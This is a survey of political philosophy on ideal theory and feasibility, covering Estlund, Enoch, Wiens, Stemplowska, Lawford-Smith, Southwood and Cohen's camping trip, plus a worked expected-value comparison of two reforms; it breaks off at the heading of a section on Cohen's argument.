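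Enoch's general principle, "Merely Circumstances", is that each agent should treat the expected behaviour of third parties like any other fact about the situation. Suppose a child is drowning in a swimming pool and a lifeguard is on duty. A decent swimmer standing nearby may have no duty to jump in. But if he knows the lifeguard will stay in her chair, he has to jump, because the child needs help and nobody else will provide it. It would be bizarre for him to ask first whether she is violating a duty by staying there.

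Enoch limits the principle to third parties because wrongdoing can matter when people deal with the wrongdoer directly, as in self-defence or punishment. He also acknowledges difficult cases, such as a shop that customers avoid because of one employee. Whether the owner may dismiss the employee could well depend on whether the customers want better service or are racists.

Liam Murphy argues against this approach in cases of aid. He thinks people need not give more to famine relief than they would have to if everyone gave their share, since it is unfair to make them cover for those who give nothing. Enoch answers that this may be a fair complaint against the other donors, but it is not much of a reply to the starving person. He also thinks his principle avoids the difficulty that led Valentini to doubt whether any single rule determines how much people should do when others shirk. He is right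 that it fits her examples, since the rich woman can do a great deal of good by giving more and the lone protester can do none. But the principle only specifies which facts people should take into account, not how much they have to sacrifice in light of those facts, which was a large part of Valentini's question.

The objection is powerful when applied to politics. Suppose that the best speed limit would be 110 kilometres per hour if everyone obeyed it, but drivers usually go about 10 per cent too fast. The authorities may do better to set the limit at 100. Drivers still ought to obey the law, but their failure to do so partly determines what the law should be. Enoch thinks that people mean something similar when they say that Marxism ignores human nature. They may grant that citizens ought to be less partial to themselves, but they think a state would be unwise to run its institutions as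 though citizens already were. If a theory says that the state ought to do so, the citizens' partiality can show that the theory is *false*. Enoch concludes that Estlund succeeds in defending hopeless standards for individuals but fails to protect political theories of this kind.

### Requirements on a whole society

If everyone treats everyone else's conduct as a fact, however, some serious failures may turn out to be nobody's fault. Southwood and Wiens recount a case from Estlund's later book, also called *Utopophobia* (2019). A patient needs one surgeon to cut out part of an organ and another to stitch the wound, but the second surgeon has gone to play golf. The first ought not to cut, because without stitches the patient would die in agony, whereas without the operation he will die fairly peacefully. Now suppose both surgeons are playing golf, and each would have done so whatever the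 other did. The patient dies although the two of them could have saved him, and each can truthfully say that turning up alone would not have helped.

Estlund answers that several people can together be required to each do their part. The surgeons violate that requirement even if neither violates a separate duty to go in and operate. A society can fail in the same way, because its members may together be required to build and comply with just institutions even though no individual member has a duty to start building while the rest refuse.

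A requirement on a group does not automatically become a requirement on its members. In Estlund's example, a group of singers has contracted to sing a three-note chord. No one singer has a duty to sing the chord, because nobody can sing it alone. Each might have a duty to sing one note, but some contributions are impossible until others have made theirs. A builder, for example, cannot fix boards to a frame that nobody has put up. By contrast, one person can vote, keep agreements and refuse to favour relatives whatever the rest do, but Estlund leaves open whether she must do so when others don't.

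It is also unclear when a society is able to do something. Estlund holds that a group can meet a standard only if each member is able to do what the group's success requires of that member. This is only a minimum condition because, as Southwood points out, each member might be able to do her own part while the members remain unable to work together. Many groups that matter in politics are also too loosely organised to count as agents. Southwood lists Estlund's book among the works that apply feasibility to some groups of this kind, but anyone who thinks that only agents can have duties will want to know who is failing when "society" fails.

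Enoch suggests that Estlund may have been talking only about society as a whole. On that reading their positions are compatible, which Estlund confirmed to him in correspondence. Enoch still thinks a political philosophy limited in this way is impoverished, because people also want to know what the state should do, what decent citizens should do when others behave badly, and what they should do themselves. There may be no general way to combine the answers, since the same person is an individual, a citizen and a member of the "we" that ought to behave better.

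Estlund can therefore still condemn a nepotistic civil service, but his verdict does not settle whether an honest official should resign. Enoch can help with that question, because he allows the official to plan around their actual colleagues. But he does not excuse those colleagues, whose nepotism is still wrong however predictable it is.

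## Do selfishness and unwillingness limit what justice can demand?

Most officials who appoint their cousins could stop if they wanted to, but some people want to behave better and can't bring themselves to do it. Critics of socialism have long made a similar claim about human beings in general, that they are by nature too selfish and too partial to their own families to live as an egalitarian theory requires. Socialists usually reply that people would be less selfish in a better society. In his 2011 article on human nature, Estlund accepts for the sake of argument that the critics are right about people, but denies that this refutes any theory of justice.

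Estlund's main example is the "Carens Market", a scheme devised by Carens. People choose jobs and earn wages much as they do now, but the state redistributes their earnings until everyone has the same income. The economy stays productive because citizens have a duty to earn as much as they can before tax, even though they end up no richer than anyone else. Carens argued that people with the right upbringing might come to behave this way. Estlund supposes that they never would, because they could not bring themselves to do it. Even then, he argues, they might have a duty to build the market *and* comply with it, though nobody should build it if people won't comply.

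### When people cannot muster the will

Estlund accepts that people have no duty to do what they are unable to do, so he needs an account of ability on which people can do things they can't bring themselves to do. He proposes that people are able to do exactly those things they would tend to succeed at if they tried and did not give up. Philosophers call this a conditional analysis because it defines an ability by what would happen if a condition were met. The words "tend to" rule out success by luck. Anyone might draw the jack of hearts from a shuffled deck, but people who try usually fail, so nobody has the ability to do it. The words "not give up" mean that a lack of motivation doesn't count as inability. A woman who would succeed if she persisted is able to succeed, even if nothing will ever get her to persist.

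He supports this with the case of Bill, who dumps his household rubbish by the road because that is easier than wrapping it and taking it to the kerb. Bill is deeply selfish, not ill, and lacks the willpower he wishes he had. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to claim that he therefore has no duty to stop. If that plea fails for Bill, it also fails when Nina, Kim and everyone else in the world make it. Estlund concludes that "typicality adds nothing", so selfishness doesn't cancel a duty even if it is part of human nature.

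The queue is a good argument against anyone who admits that Bill has a duty but thinks human nature excuses the rest of us. It does not show that Bill has the duty. Estlund relies on readers' reactions to the case, and on a comparison with cruelty, to support that claim. If people turned out to be naturally cruel, nobody would infer that they had no duty to be kinder, so the same inference from natural selfishness must also be bad.

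Some partiality seems permissible. Plato wanted parents to give up their babies for the community to raise, but few people think justice requires that. Estlund suggests that if parents may refuse, it is because their attachment is reasonable, not because it is common. He treats an objection to Carens in the same way. The political theorist Donald Moon objected that a composer whose music did not sell would be failing in her duty to earn, and Carens agreed that the duty was too demanding. But the composer's defence is that her work is worth doing, which would be true even if hardly anyone else wanted to compose.

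Estlund allows an exception for some "clinical" cases, such as addictions, phobias and compulsions, which may cancel a duty. He admits that the category is vague, and a normal fear of heights is harder to classify. Suppose a woman could save several lives by crossing a glass bridge 4,000 feet above a river, but can't make herself step onto it. Estlund thinks that her fear may excuse her, so that she deserves less blame, but that she still ought to have crossed. The excuse also depends on her motives. If she would cross to save a cat but not a person, her fear does not explain her failure.

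Some critics think Estlund draws the line in the wrong place. *Which Limitations Block Requirements?* objects that he lets theories of justice make allowances for limits on people's understanding but not for limits on their motivation, and has no principled way to separate the two. Southwood and Gilabert (2016) argue that if defenders of the conditional analysis explain away the cases in which people can't bring themselves to act, they expose the analysis to other counterexamples.

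### Should justice accommodate resentment?

Estlund uses the same reasoning against Rawls, whose imagined representatives reject principles that people could not stay committed to. Suppose talented people naturally resented less talented people doing as well as they did, and this resentment would wreck an egalitarian society. The representatives would then have to choose principles that gave more to the talented. Estlund accepts that a government might have good reason to appease such people, but he argues that Rawls's method would make appeasing them part of *perfect* justice, which he finds implausible.

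Moen, in *How Do You Like Your Justice, Bent or Unbent?*, replies that this dispute is verbal. Rawls wants principles of justice to perform a function, which they can do only if they are sensitive to human motives. In Moen's view, Estlund does not challenge Rawls's reasons for this and only insists on a different meaning of "justice". Moen is partly right, since both philosophers could recommend the same policy to the government. But the dispute is not only verbal, because they would still disagree about whether the less talented had a legitimate complaint when they received less because others resented them.

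### Trying in good faith

Wiens (2015), in *Motivational Limitations on the Demands of Justice*, accepts Estlund's analysis for the sake of argument and asks what it means to "try and not give up". He compares two would-be authors. Danny writes a few pages, finds it hard work, and can't be bothered to continue. Claudia writes beautifully and works for a year, but despair and lack of confidence eventually defeat her. She starts again with a new idea a couple of years later, and the same thing happens several more times. Wiens thinks Danny may well be able to write a book and Claudia is not, although both gave up.

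To explain the difference, he suggests that a person is able to do something if and only if she would tend to succeed given repeated attempts *in good faith*. Danny's laziness does not count against his ability, because he has made no serious attempt. Claudia has tried seriously but lacks the resilience to finish. On this version of the test, if people sincerely and repeatedly try to meet a demand and their motivation still fails, they are unable to meet it and have no duty to.

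Wiens then argues that Estlund's phrase "tend to succeed" must mean something like "be likely enough to succeed", so we have to consider the whole range of ways Claudia's sincere attempts might go. In his illustration, she is able to write a book if she finishes it in 75% of these possibilities, but not if she finishes it in only 5%. He concludes that what people can do depends partly on how likely they are to find the motivation, so even ideal theory has to work with motives that people are likely enough to have.

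His political example is a country under a paranoid dictator who would give up power if 2% of the population joined a sustained protest, though nobody knows this. Maggie is typical of the most committed 2%. She repeatedly resolves to tell her husband or a friend that she opposes the regime, but each time she is too frightened to speak, because an informer could get her whole family killed. Wiens infers that Maggie is unable to join an opposition movement. Estlund holds that a society can do something only if its members are able to do their parts. On that view, Maggie's society is unable to build a democracy and so has no duty to build one.

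Maggie's case is not the best test of the theory, because many people would say that nobody has a duty to risk their children's lives in this way, whether or not they are able to. Wiens replies that her inability could cancel the duty on its own, even if the danger would also cancel it. That is possible, but a case with two sufficient explanations gives little support to either.

Estlund (2015), in *Reply to Wiens*, compares such fears to those of climbing a high ladder. Most people climb the first rungs easily, then reach some that they are very reluctant to climb, and much higher up may panic so badly that they can't think straight. Only the panic makes them unable to go on. By Estlund's own test, Maggie is unable to speak out if her fear stops her from breathing or speaking properly, since persisting would not help. But he sees no reason to call her unable if she stops trying simply because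 she finds the prospect too frightening.

He offers two counterexamples to the good-faith test. Tal leaves his legal practice to write a book, works hard at it for months, and then reluctantly returns to the law because he misses it. It is odd to say that he was unable to write the book. Janna correctly believes that she has a duty not to invest in companies in apartheid South Africa. She keeps her money out for a long time and can afford to forgo the profits, but eventually they become too tempting. Wiens's test seems to imply that she is unable to stay out and so has no duty to.

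In *Rejoinder to Estlund*, Wiens (2016) answers that Tal changed his mind about what he wanted, whereas Claudia still thinks that writing a book is the best thing she could do with her life. He leaves the necessary amendment to the reader. Estlund uses "ought implies can" to infer from Janna's duty that she is able to fulfil it, but Wiens points out that someone could equally infer from her inability that she has no duty. He suspects that those who insist on her duty already assume that she is able. He thinks the same about Bill, whom people find hard to imagine as anything but a jerk. If Bill sincerely tried week after week not to dump his rubbish by the road and still did, they might agree that he couldn't help it.

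Wiens also denies that his side has to accept Estlund's analysis of ability. A person who would fail even if she tried may be unable, but it does not follow that everyone who would succeed by trying is able, because ability might also require the motivation to try. Estlund would then need an independent argument for his analysis, and Wiens is right that the case of Bill is a weak foundation for it.

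Even so, Janna is a problem for Wiens, because she stayed out of South Africa for years, which is good evidence that she can, and only money is tempting her back. Cruelty is also a problem for him, because if people sincerely struggled against cruel impulses and usually lost, his test would imply that they had no duty to resist. He mentions a suggestion that "ought implies can" might cover duties to act but not duties to refrain, so that cruelty would still be wrong. Estlund answers that standing by can also be cruel, for instance when someone could easily rescue a victim from vicious ridicule, and Wiens's rejoinder does not address this.

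If Wiens is right, *some* failures of will cancel duties, but his exemption covers only people who keep trying in earnest. Most tax evaders do not make a sustained effort to file an honest return, so the exemption gives little support to critics who appeal to ordinary selfishness.

### Three tests for a doctor's extra hours

Zofia Stemplowska also thinks Estlund counts too many actions as feasible. In *The incentives account of feasibility*, Stemplowska (2020) proposes that an action is feasible if some incentive would make the agent likely to perform it successfully. Carey (2025), in *A Multifunctional Account of Political Feasibility*, quotes her fuller statement, which requires the incentive to be conceivable but doesn't require anyone to be able to offer it. Bill would presumably take his rubbish to the kerb for a thousand pounds, so he is merely unwilling. Someone with a severe phobia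 might not cross the glass bridge whatever the incentive. Stemplowska can therefore treat many clinical cases as incapacity without making a separate exception.

A conceivable incentive may be monstrous. Estlund notes that amputating thieves' hands might end theft. No state should do this, but thieves are still guilty if the state refrains. Similarly, Stemplowska can appeal to a terrible threat to establish what a person is able to do without recommending that anyone make the threat.

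One of Estlund's own examples is useful for comparing the tests. A doctor can't bring herself to work four more hours a week to help another dozen patients, but would do so for slightly higher pay than other people get. How the tests apply to her depends on details of her psychology:

| The doctor | Estlund | Wiens | Stemplowska |
|---|---|---|---|
| never tries, but would work the hours for more money | able | probably able | feasible |
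| sincerely tries several times and gives up, but would persist for more money | able | unable | feasible |
| would not try for any conceivable incentive | able, unless her case is clinical | unclear, since his test concerns what happens when people try | not feasible |

The first doctor is the one people usually have in mind when they say that high earners need high pay, and she has little excuse under any of the tests. On Stemplowska's test, her willingness to work for more money is evidence that she can do the work. A defender of high pay could object that justice requires her to work the extra hours without more money, and that her willingness to work them for a pay rise doesn't show that she can do this. But the test allows incentives other than pay. If she would work the hours at her present salary to save her own child, for example, then working them without extra pay is feasible too.

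Wiens's test is more lenient about long and difficult careers. He imagines a theory of justice on which doctors and janitors take home the same income, and notes that medicine involves far more training, effort and stress. A student who kept starting a medical degree and losing heart would be in much the same position as Claudia. So equal pay might be too demanding for some would-be doctors, even if it isn't very demanding for a qualified one.

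A health ministry deciding what to pay doctors next year would need different information. Carey argues that people use judgements of feasibility to make predictions as well as to assign blame, and the ministry needs to predict how many hours doctors will work. As Enoch argued, it should treat their reluctance as a fact even if they are wrong to be reluctant. If higher pay is the only acceptable way to get patients seen, the ministry may have to offer it, but that does not show that the doctors are entitled to hold out for it.

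### Cohen's camping trip

Cohen doubted that selfishness was the main obstacle to socialism. In *Why Not Socialism?* (2009), he describes a camping trip on which friends share their pots, canoes and fishing rods and divide the chores so that everyone has a good time. One camper demands better fish because he is an excellent angler. Another finds an apple tree and wants favours in return for telling the others where it is. Cohen expects readers to find these demands obnoxious and to prefer the trip without them. The campers live by a strong principle of equality and a principle of community. Under the second, they help each other because help is needed, not to get something in return.

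He then asks whether a whole society could live like this. People might be too selfish, or they might be generous enough but have no way to organise a large economy around their generosity. Cohen thinks the second problem is the main one. Nearly everyone is both selfish and generous, and markets are a well-tested way to run an economy on selfishness. Nobody has an equally good design for running one on generosity, because millions of strangers can't simply ask each other what they need, as campers can. He sees this as a reason to keep looking, and discusses one attempt, the Carens Market, which would use prices to show what people want without using private gain to motivate them.

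Cohen's diagnosis is only partly convincing, because the problems of selfishness and design are hard to separate. A design has to work with some particular level of generosity, and the Carens Market would fail if too many people slacked off. But he is right that the people running a steelworks would need more than kindness to know how much steel to make.

The philosopher Jason Brennan answered Cohen with a parody, *Why Not Capitalism?* (2014), set in the village from the children's programme *Mickey Mouse Clubhouse*. The characters own property, run businesses and trade, and are always kind to one another. Brennan argues that, by Cohen's reasoning, the village would show that capitalism is the better system. He objects that Cohen compares socialism among ideal people with capitalism among real, greedy ones, so the camping trip may be attractive because the campers are nice, not because they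 share their equipment. Brennan also argues that capitalism would be better even among perfect people, since they could use their own property for their own projects, and those who preferred to live communally could do so.

In a 2025 article in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Sean Ingham and Wiens distinguish three mistakes that theorists make when they compare imagined institutions. A comparison is *obscure* if the theorist does not specify one of the alternatives well enough, *mismatched* if relevant background conditions differ between the alternatives, and *irrelevant* if the theorist assumes conditions that do not suit the purpose of the comparison. Critics have accused Cohen of all three. They object that he does not explain how a socialist country would decide what to produce, that his campers have better characters than the traders he compares them with, and that a short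 trip among friends may be a poor guide to a nation of strangers. Ingham and Wiens reconstruct the thought experiment to show how theorists can avoid these mistakes by treating such scenarios as models and choosing deliberately what to leave out.

We can fix the mismatch by keeping the campers the same and changing only the rules. Suppose the same generous friends each own some of the equipment. The one with the canoe will probably lend it to anyone who asks, and the trip may be almost as pleasant as before. If the campers are selfish, they may quarrel over the washing-up under common ownership and bargain hard over the canoe under private ownership. So much of what people like about Cohen's trip seems to come from the campers' generosity. This weakens his case for common ownership more than his case for community, because Brennan's villagers also help each other out of kindness.

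Whether the comparison is also irrelevant depends on its purpose. Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2014), a group blog, describes a dispute between Cohen and the philosopher David Schmidtz, who holds that principles of justice are meant to tell people how to live together when they can't count on each other to be virtuous. For that purpose, a camp full of saints is the wrong model under either set of rules. But someone who wants to know which ways of living together are worth hoping for can reasonably imagine more generous people, as long as they imagine the same people in every system they compare.

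## What makes a political outcome feasible, and by how much?

Cohen's campers happily share their canoes, but a country may not be able to run on the same terms. Whether it could is a question of feasibility, which political philosophers began to analyse in detail only this century. Most start from the rough idea that an outcome is feasible if somebody could bring it about. They disagree about how strictly to interpret "could", whether feasibility comes in degrees, and how far people's motives affect it.

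### Hard and soft constraints

One of the two leading accounts comes from the philosophers Pablo Gilabert and Holly Lawford-Smith. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility* (2012), treat feasibility as a relation between agents, actions, outcomes and a historical context. On this view, the question whether open borders are feasible is incomplete until someone specifies who would open them, how and when. They propose two tests, both of which Hamlin (2017), in *Feasibility Four Ways*, quotes:

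- The binary test separates the feasible from the infeasible. An agent can feasibly bring about an outcome by some action only if doing so is compatible with every hard constraint.
- The scalar test ranks outcomes by degree. One outcome is more feasible for one agent than another outcome is for another agent if, given the soft constraints, the first agent would be more likely to succeed by trying.

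A hard constraint is a limit that no agent can ever overcome. For example, no government can give every citizen more than the average income, because that would be a contradiction. Lawford-Smith (2012), in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, also uses the term for some temporary limits and for limits on particular agents. A builder can't spend more this year than he could earn, beg, borrow or steal, and someone who speaks only English can't give a speech in Portuguese this afternoon.

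Soft constraints make success less likely without ruling it out. The main ones are economic, institutional and cultural. A socialist party in a capitalist country can win support for its reforms, but the existing economy and people's attachment to it make this harder. Governments and campaigners can weaken soft constraints, for instance by educating people over a generation.

Lawford-Smith defines both tests in terms of probability. Let P(O | A) be the probability of an outcome O if an agent performs an action A. Then O is feasible in the binary sense if some agent has an available action for which P(O | A) is greater than zero. Its degree of feasibility is the highest P(O | A) among the available actions. She gives the example of a vineyard whose grapes will soon go bad. A fruit-pickers' union would very probably harvest them all in time, while a lone picker almost certainly would not. If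 the lone picker's chance is even slightly above zero, the harvest is feasible in the binary sense in both cases, and only the scalar test distinguishes them.

Lawford-Smith therefore expects the binary test to rule out few outcomes. She wants it to be weak, because a strict test could exclude very good outcomes too hastily. But the test is so weak that almost every outcome passes. Southwood and Wiens point out that an Australian prime minister could physically take some course of action with a tiny chance of producing a Marxist utopia, so the utopia counts as feasible under this test.

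The scalar test depends on whose action is in question. Lawford-Smith assumes that the person or group acting will try, but treats everyone else's motives as soft constraints. It is highly feasible for Kim Jong-un to let North Koreans leave, since he only has to decide to. It is not very feasible for Australia to take them in, because Australia cannot make him let them leave. Under this test, the effort an action takes does not affect its feasibility. A husband who could save his marriage only by staging his wife's favourite opera would need all his time and money to do it, but staging it is still one of his options. Betting everything on black at a casino is easy, but the gambler has a slightly less than even chance of doubling his money.

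### Reaching an outcome and keeping it

An outcome is *accessible* if an agent could choose some action that could produce it. Lawford-Smith adds that the outcome should be *stable*, meaning it would last. A revolutionary government might introduce equal incomes for a month and then lose control as people turned to a black market. Critics would be unlikely to accept that month as proof that equal incomes are feasible.

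Wiens thinks stability is something we may want from an outcome, not part of what makes it feasible. It is feasible to balance a spinning top on its point, although a nudge will knock it over. The disagreement matters less if people define the outcome to include how long it lasts. Equal incomes for a month and equal incomes for a century are different goals, and the first may be feasible when the second is not. Lawford-Smith suggests much the same, since she thinks political recommendations usually come with such a period.

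Feasibility also changes over time, so a claim about it needs a date. Lawford-Smith can't speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class and learn it. Citizens who have not registered cannot vote today, but it would be odd to call their voting in next month's election infeasible if they can register online in a few minutes.

Gheaus's duty to make justice possible for later people is an example of what Gilabert calls a "dynamic" duty. Hamlin's example of a disease without a vaccine shows how such duties could arise. A health ministry cannot eradicate the disease with present knowledge, but the value of eradicating it is a reason to pay for research. Hamlin distinguishes *absolute* feasibility, which depends on the true laws of nature and the resources that exist, from feasibility *relative* to what people know at the time. In the early twentieth century, space flight was feasible in the absolute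 sense but not relative to what engineers then knew. The absolute sense is hard to use as a guide because people in 1900 had no reliable way to tell space flight from things that would turn out to be impossible.

### Probability, with and without trying

On the simplest probability account, it is feasible for someone to do something if and only if she is likely enough to do it. Estlund's chicken dance already counts against this, and Southwood, in *Feasibility as deliberation-worthiness* (2022), adds that being unlikely to do something doesn't stop someone from deliberating about it. The account is even less plausible in politics, because it implies that a government could make any reform infeasible by refusing it stubbornly enough.

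Geoffrey Brennan and Southwood proposed in 2007 that an outcome is feasible if it has a reasonable probability of success *conditional on trying*. Like Estlund's similar test of ability, this account doesn't treat ordinary reluctance as making an outcome infeasible. Southwood has since given it up because of cases like that of Alarice, a world-class pianist with a pathological aversion to the simple tune "Chopsticks", which she associates with a terrible event in her childhood. She would play it easily if she tried, but she is psychologically incapable of deciding to try. The conditional account implies that it is feasible for her to play it, which seems wrong. Stemplowska's test of conceivable incentives avoids this result.

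Groups raise a more important difficulty. If everyone alive decided to treat everyone else with kindness, there would be world peace. The chance of success if they all tried is therefore excellent, but they have no way of deciding together to try. As Stemplowska observes, many collective actions seem infeasible because people could never agree to attempt them, even if they would be easy once agreed. Lawford-Smith partly answers this by assuming that only one agent tries and treating everyone else's conduct as part of the circumstances. But then the feasibility of peace will be very different for a lone campaigner, a government and the United Nations, and peace will have no single degree of feasibility.

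### The feasibility frontier

Wiens starts from the economist's production possibility frontier, which marks the limit of what an economy can produce with its resources. For example, a government might have $10 million to spend on new schools and clinics that cost $1 million each. On a graph with schools along the bottom and clinics up the side, the frontier is the straight line between ten schools and ten clinics, and any mix on that line uses the whole budget. Four of each falls inside the line and leaves $2 million unspent, while eight of each falls outside it because the total would be $16 million.

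In *Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier*, Wiens (2014) extends this idea to resources of every kind, including technology, institutional capacity and motivation. Suppose the government also needs support from legislators and has only twelve units of it. Each school uses one unit and each clinic uses two, because clinics are more controversial. The government can afford six schools and four clinics, but they would take fourteen units of support. The frontier now follows the old line only from ten schools and no clinics to eight schools and two clinics. It then bends, and each additional clinic means two fewer schools, until it ends at six clinics and no schools.

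Nobody can really measure support in units like these, and Wiens uses similar numbers only to simplify. He argues that a plan must meet all its requirements *together*. A government might have enough money for one project and enough goodwill for another without being able to carry out both. Hamlin's related point about "co-feasibility" is that several actions may each be feasible alone even though doing one rules out the rest.

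Governments can also convert one resource into another. Suppose a public campaign costs $1 million and wins two more units of support. The government could then build four schools and five clinics, which it previously lacked the support to do, but it could no longer afford ten schools. Wiens calls a stock of resources *attainable* if people could reach it from their present stock through such conversions and investments. He holds that an outcome is feasible only if some attainable stock would enable people to bring it about.

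By this standard, four schools and five clinics were feasible before the campaign began. Wiens concludes that dynamic duties make no sense as duties to make an infeasible goal feasible, because a goal people can reach through a long series of steps is already feasible. Again, specifying a date removes much of the disagreement. The buildings may be infeasible this month but feasible within two years, and Gilabert can describe campaigning as a duty that helps bring about the later result. An advantage of Wiens's usage is that it requires people to say what the steps are.

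Wiens has two main objections to Lawford-Smith's account. First, ordinary judgements of infeasibility often concern economic and institutional limits, which her binary test ignores. When Nigeria's president Goodluck Jonathan said in 2012 that 2017 was not a feasible date for an African free trade area, he meant that conditions on the continent would not be suitable by then, not that a law of nature ruled it out. Second, she leaves out the agent's own motives. Wiens counts a motive as a limit only if people find themselves *incapable* of choosing otherwise, and he stresses that such people need not be bad. Governments that want to cooperate may be too afraid to do so when the stakes are high and they have no assurance that others will join in. He thinks economic cooperation between the world wars may have broken down for this reason.

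Wiens keeps moral judgements out of the feasibility frontier. Some philosophers define the feasible as what people can achieve without unacceptable harm, so that a reform requiring massacres would be infeasible. Wiens would call such a reform feasible but terrible. If a country could become more equal only under a dictatorship, greater equality would be feasible there but less desirable. This usage seems clearer, since it lets people see whether they are rejecting a proposal because it cannot be done or because of what it would take.

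Hamlin thinks the differences between the two accounts are fairly minor, and is more interested in what kind of obstacle stands in the way. He distinguishes feasibility with respect to resources, values, human conduct and institutions. Under values, for instance, he would ask whether full equality is compatible with an acceptable degree of personal freedom. The two might be incompatible by their nature, in which case more resources or goodwill would not help.

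Wiens doubts that anyone can estimate his frontier with confidence beyond the medium term, because they would have to predict how institutions, motives and technology will affect one another over many steps. The graph of schools and clinics helps us think about constraints, but a political theorist can't draw the equivalent for a society two centuries from now.

### What past reforms prove

Campaigners often point to history when told that their goals are infeasible. The philosopher Thomas Pogge cites the 11,000 people of Manchester who signed a petition against slavery in 1787. In 2013 the British foreign secretary William Hague argued that governments could eradicate sexual violence in war, since people had once thought it impossible to end the slave trade. Southwood and Wiens, in *“Actual” Does Not Imply “Feasible”* (2016), call this the Appeal to History. Its supporters reason that a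 reform once thought infeasible happened, that whatever happened must have been feasible beforehand, and that today's ambitious proposals may well be feasible too.

Southwood and Wiens argue that an outcome can occur without having been feasible. They imagine a mining company that needs $10 billion by next week to avoid bankruptcy. Having run out of other ideas, its directors buy a lottery ticket. If they won, the company would survive, but it would be odd to say that its survival had been feasible all along. Southwood and Wiens call an outcome a fluke if it occurs in too small a proportion of the possible worlds that share the relevant circumstances. The lottery win is a fluke because slightly different conditions during the draw would have produced another winner. Another example is surviving a jump from a plane without a parachute, which some people have done.

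Defining "feasible" as physically possible would make everything that happens feasible, but Southwood and Wiens argue that it would also ruin the Appeal to History. Hardly anyone in the eighteenth century thought that abolishing slavery would break the laws of physics, so abolition would no longer be an example of something that seemed infeasible and happened anyway. Nor would today's reformers need help from history, because their proposals are obviously physically possible. The appeal requires a stricter meaning of "feasible", and any suitable one excludes flukes.

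Southwood notes that the argument is also awkward for Wiens's frontier. On Wiens's model, an outcome passes if it occurs in at least one possible future consistent with present resources and the ways people can use them, so the lottery win passes. Wiens accepts this because he offers the frontier only as a necessary condition for feasibility, but it means that some points inside the frontier may not be feasible.

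Southwood and Wiens argue that the fact that slavery was abolished doesn't rule out that its abolition was a fluke, though they don't claim that it was. Whether an event is a fluke can depend on how we describe it. They imagine a professor with one brilliant student and several hopeless ones. If Anton, one of the hopeless students, gets a post at a top university, his success is a fluke, but it may be no fluke that *one* of the professor's students got such a post. Similarly, a particular bill might pass by two votes because an opponent was ill, even though a similar bill would very probably have passed within a few years.

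A better use of history is to find out how a reform came about and then ask whether similar conditions and mechanisms exist now. Repeated success is also useful evidence. Many countries abolished slavery and gave women the vote, which is hard to attribute to luck, though they did influence one another. Rawls's favourite example, religious toleration, is fairly strong for this reason. A reform that succeeded only once, in unusual circumstances, is much weaker evidence of what else is feasible.

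### What judgements of feasibility are for

*Making sense of feasibility constraints. An agent-centered account* raises a different objection to the two leading accounts, which is that they describe constraints from an observer's point of view and so do little to guide a person who has to act. Southwood starts with that person instead, and suggests that the purpose of feasibility judgements is to settle which actions are worth deliberating about. Once we know this, he suggests, we can stop searching for a single kind of probability or possibility that feasibility "really" is.

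He compares deliberation to a state's legal jurisdiction. Australia can pass a wise or foolish law about mopeds in Australia, but it can't validly require skateboarders in New Zealand to wear helmets. An action falls outside a person's "deliberative jurisdiction" if her decision couldn't settle whether it happens. She might be unable to perform it, or unable to bring herself to decide on it, as Alarice is. Or her decision might have too little influence on the result, as when someone tries to hit a bullseye a hundred times in a row blindfolded. Leaving a screaming toddler behind in a supermarket is well within a parent's jurisdiction, and a decent parent won't consider it only because it would be heinous.

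Southwood argues that feasibility determines which options are available but does not help us choose among them. Suppose a surfer recovering from an injury asks whether to take up the sport again. Her enjoyment of it is a reason to return, and the danger is a reason not to. Her ability to surf is not a reason either way, and only makes the question worth asking. This is persuasive about feasibility in the binary sense, in which an option is either feasible or not. But Carey objects that people also use degrees of feasibility to choose between available options. The surfer would surely be right to care about her chances of getting back to her old standard.

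The philosopher Daniel Guillery argues against existing attempts to give "feasible" a single binary definition. He thinks the word has many senses, each of which holds different facts fixed. A minister who calls a carbon tax infeasible may be holding fixed the current parliament, voters' opinions or only the available technology. The tax could be infeasible in the first sense and feasible in the other two. Someone who rejects a proposal as infeasible therefore has to explain which facts she is holding fixed, and why a moral or political theory should hold them fixed too. Guillery's view also makes the quotation from President Jonathan less damaging to Lawford-Smith, who can say that Jonathan was holding more facts fixed than her binary test does.

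Carey also favours several kinds of feasibility judgement over one, but he sorts them by purpose. People judge feasibility to assign blame, to make predictions, to decide what to deliberate about, and to compare a proposal with something similar that has worked elsewhere. Predictions matter to campaigners against the death penalty, for instance, if voters care more about the cost of executions than about human dignity. A person who has abandoned several demanding projects may even need to predict her own conduct when considering another.

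Carey sees no obvious reason to reserve "feasible" for one of these purposes rather than another, and he argues that people would still need to distinguish the purposes even if the others were given different names. He leaves open how to choose between rival accounts that serve the same purpose, such as Estlund's and Stemplowska's accounts of blame. But his approach explains why philosophers with apparently incompatible definitions can each find examples that fit their own.

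### Two reforms compared

Suppose a government can attempt only one of two reforms. The modest one has a 0.8 chance of doing 40 units of good and does no harm if it fails. The ambitious one has a 0.2 chance of doing 100 units of good and does 20 units of harm if it fails. Expected value is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability.

| Reform | Value if it succeeds | Chance of success | Value if it fails | Expected value |
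|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 40 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 × 40 = 32 |
| Ambitious | 100 | 0.2 | −20 | (0.2 × 100) − (0.8 × 20) = 4 |

The modest reform scores 32 and the ambitious reform scores 4. This calculation already accounts for feasibility through the chance of success. An adviser who then marked the ambitious reform down for being "not very feasible" would be counting the same low probability twice.

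Excluding the ambitious reform as infeasible is a different step. Suppose the adviser ignores any option with less than a 0.25 chance of success. The government still chooses the modest reform. But if the ambitious reform would do 300 units of good, its expected value would be 60 minus 16, or 44, which is more than the modest reform's 32. The rule would still exclude it. The adviser would need a reason for this other than the low chance of success, which the calculation already includes. Lawford-Smith therefore thinks that an outcome with low feasibility can be worth pursuing if it would be good enough.

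The government also has to use the right probability. Suppose 0.2 is the chance of success *provided that it sees the reform through*, as on the conditional account. If there is an even chance that the government will give up halfway, doing the same harm as any other failure, the overall chance of success is 0.1. The expected value of the ambitious reform, at its original 100 units, then falls to 10 minus 18, or −8. A civil servant who advises on whether to start should use 0.1, even if the ministers would be to blame for giving up.

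## Do basic moral principles depend on facts about the world?

A government choosing between two reforms needs facts about their costs and chances of success, but G. A. Cohen argued that the most basic principles behind such a choice do not depend on any facts. He made this argument in "Facts and Principles" (2003) and expanded it in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008), where his main target was Rawls. Rawls thought principles of justice have to suit the conditions of human life. Cohen replied that this confuses justice with the rules people have good reason to adopt.

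### Cohen's argument

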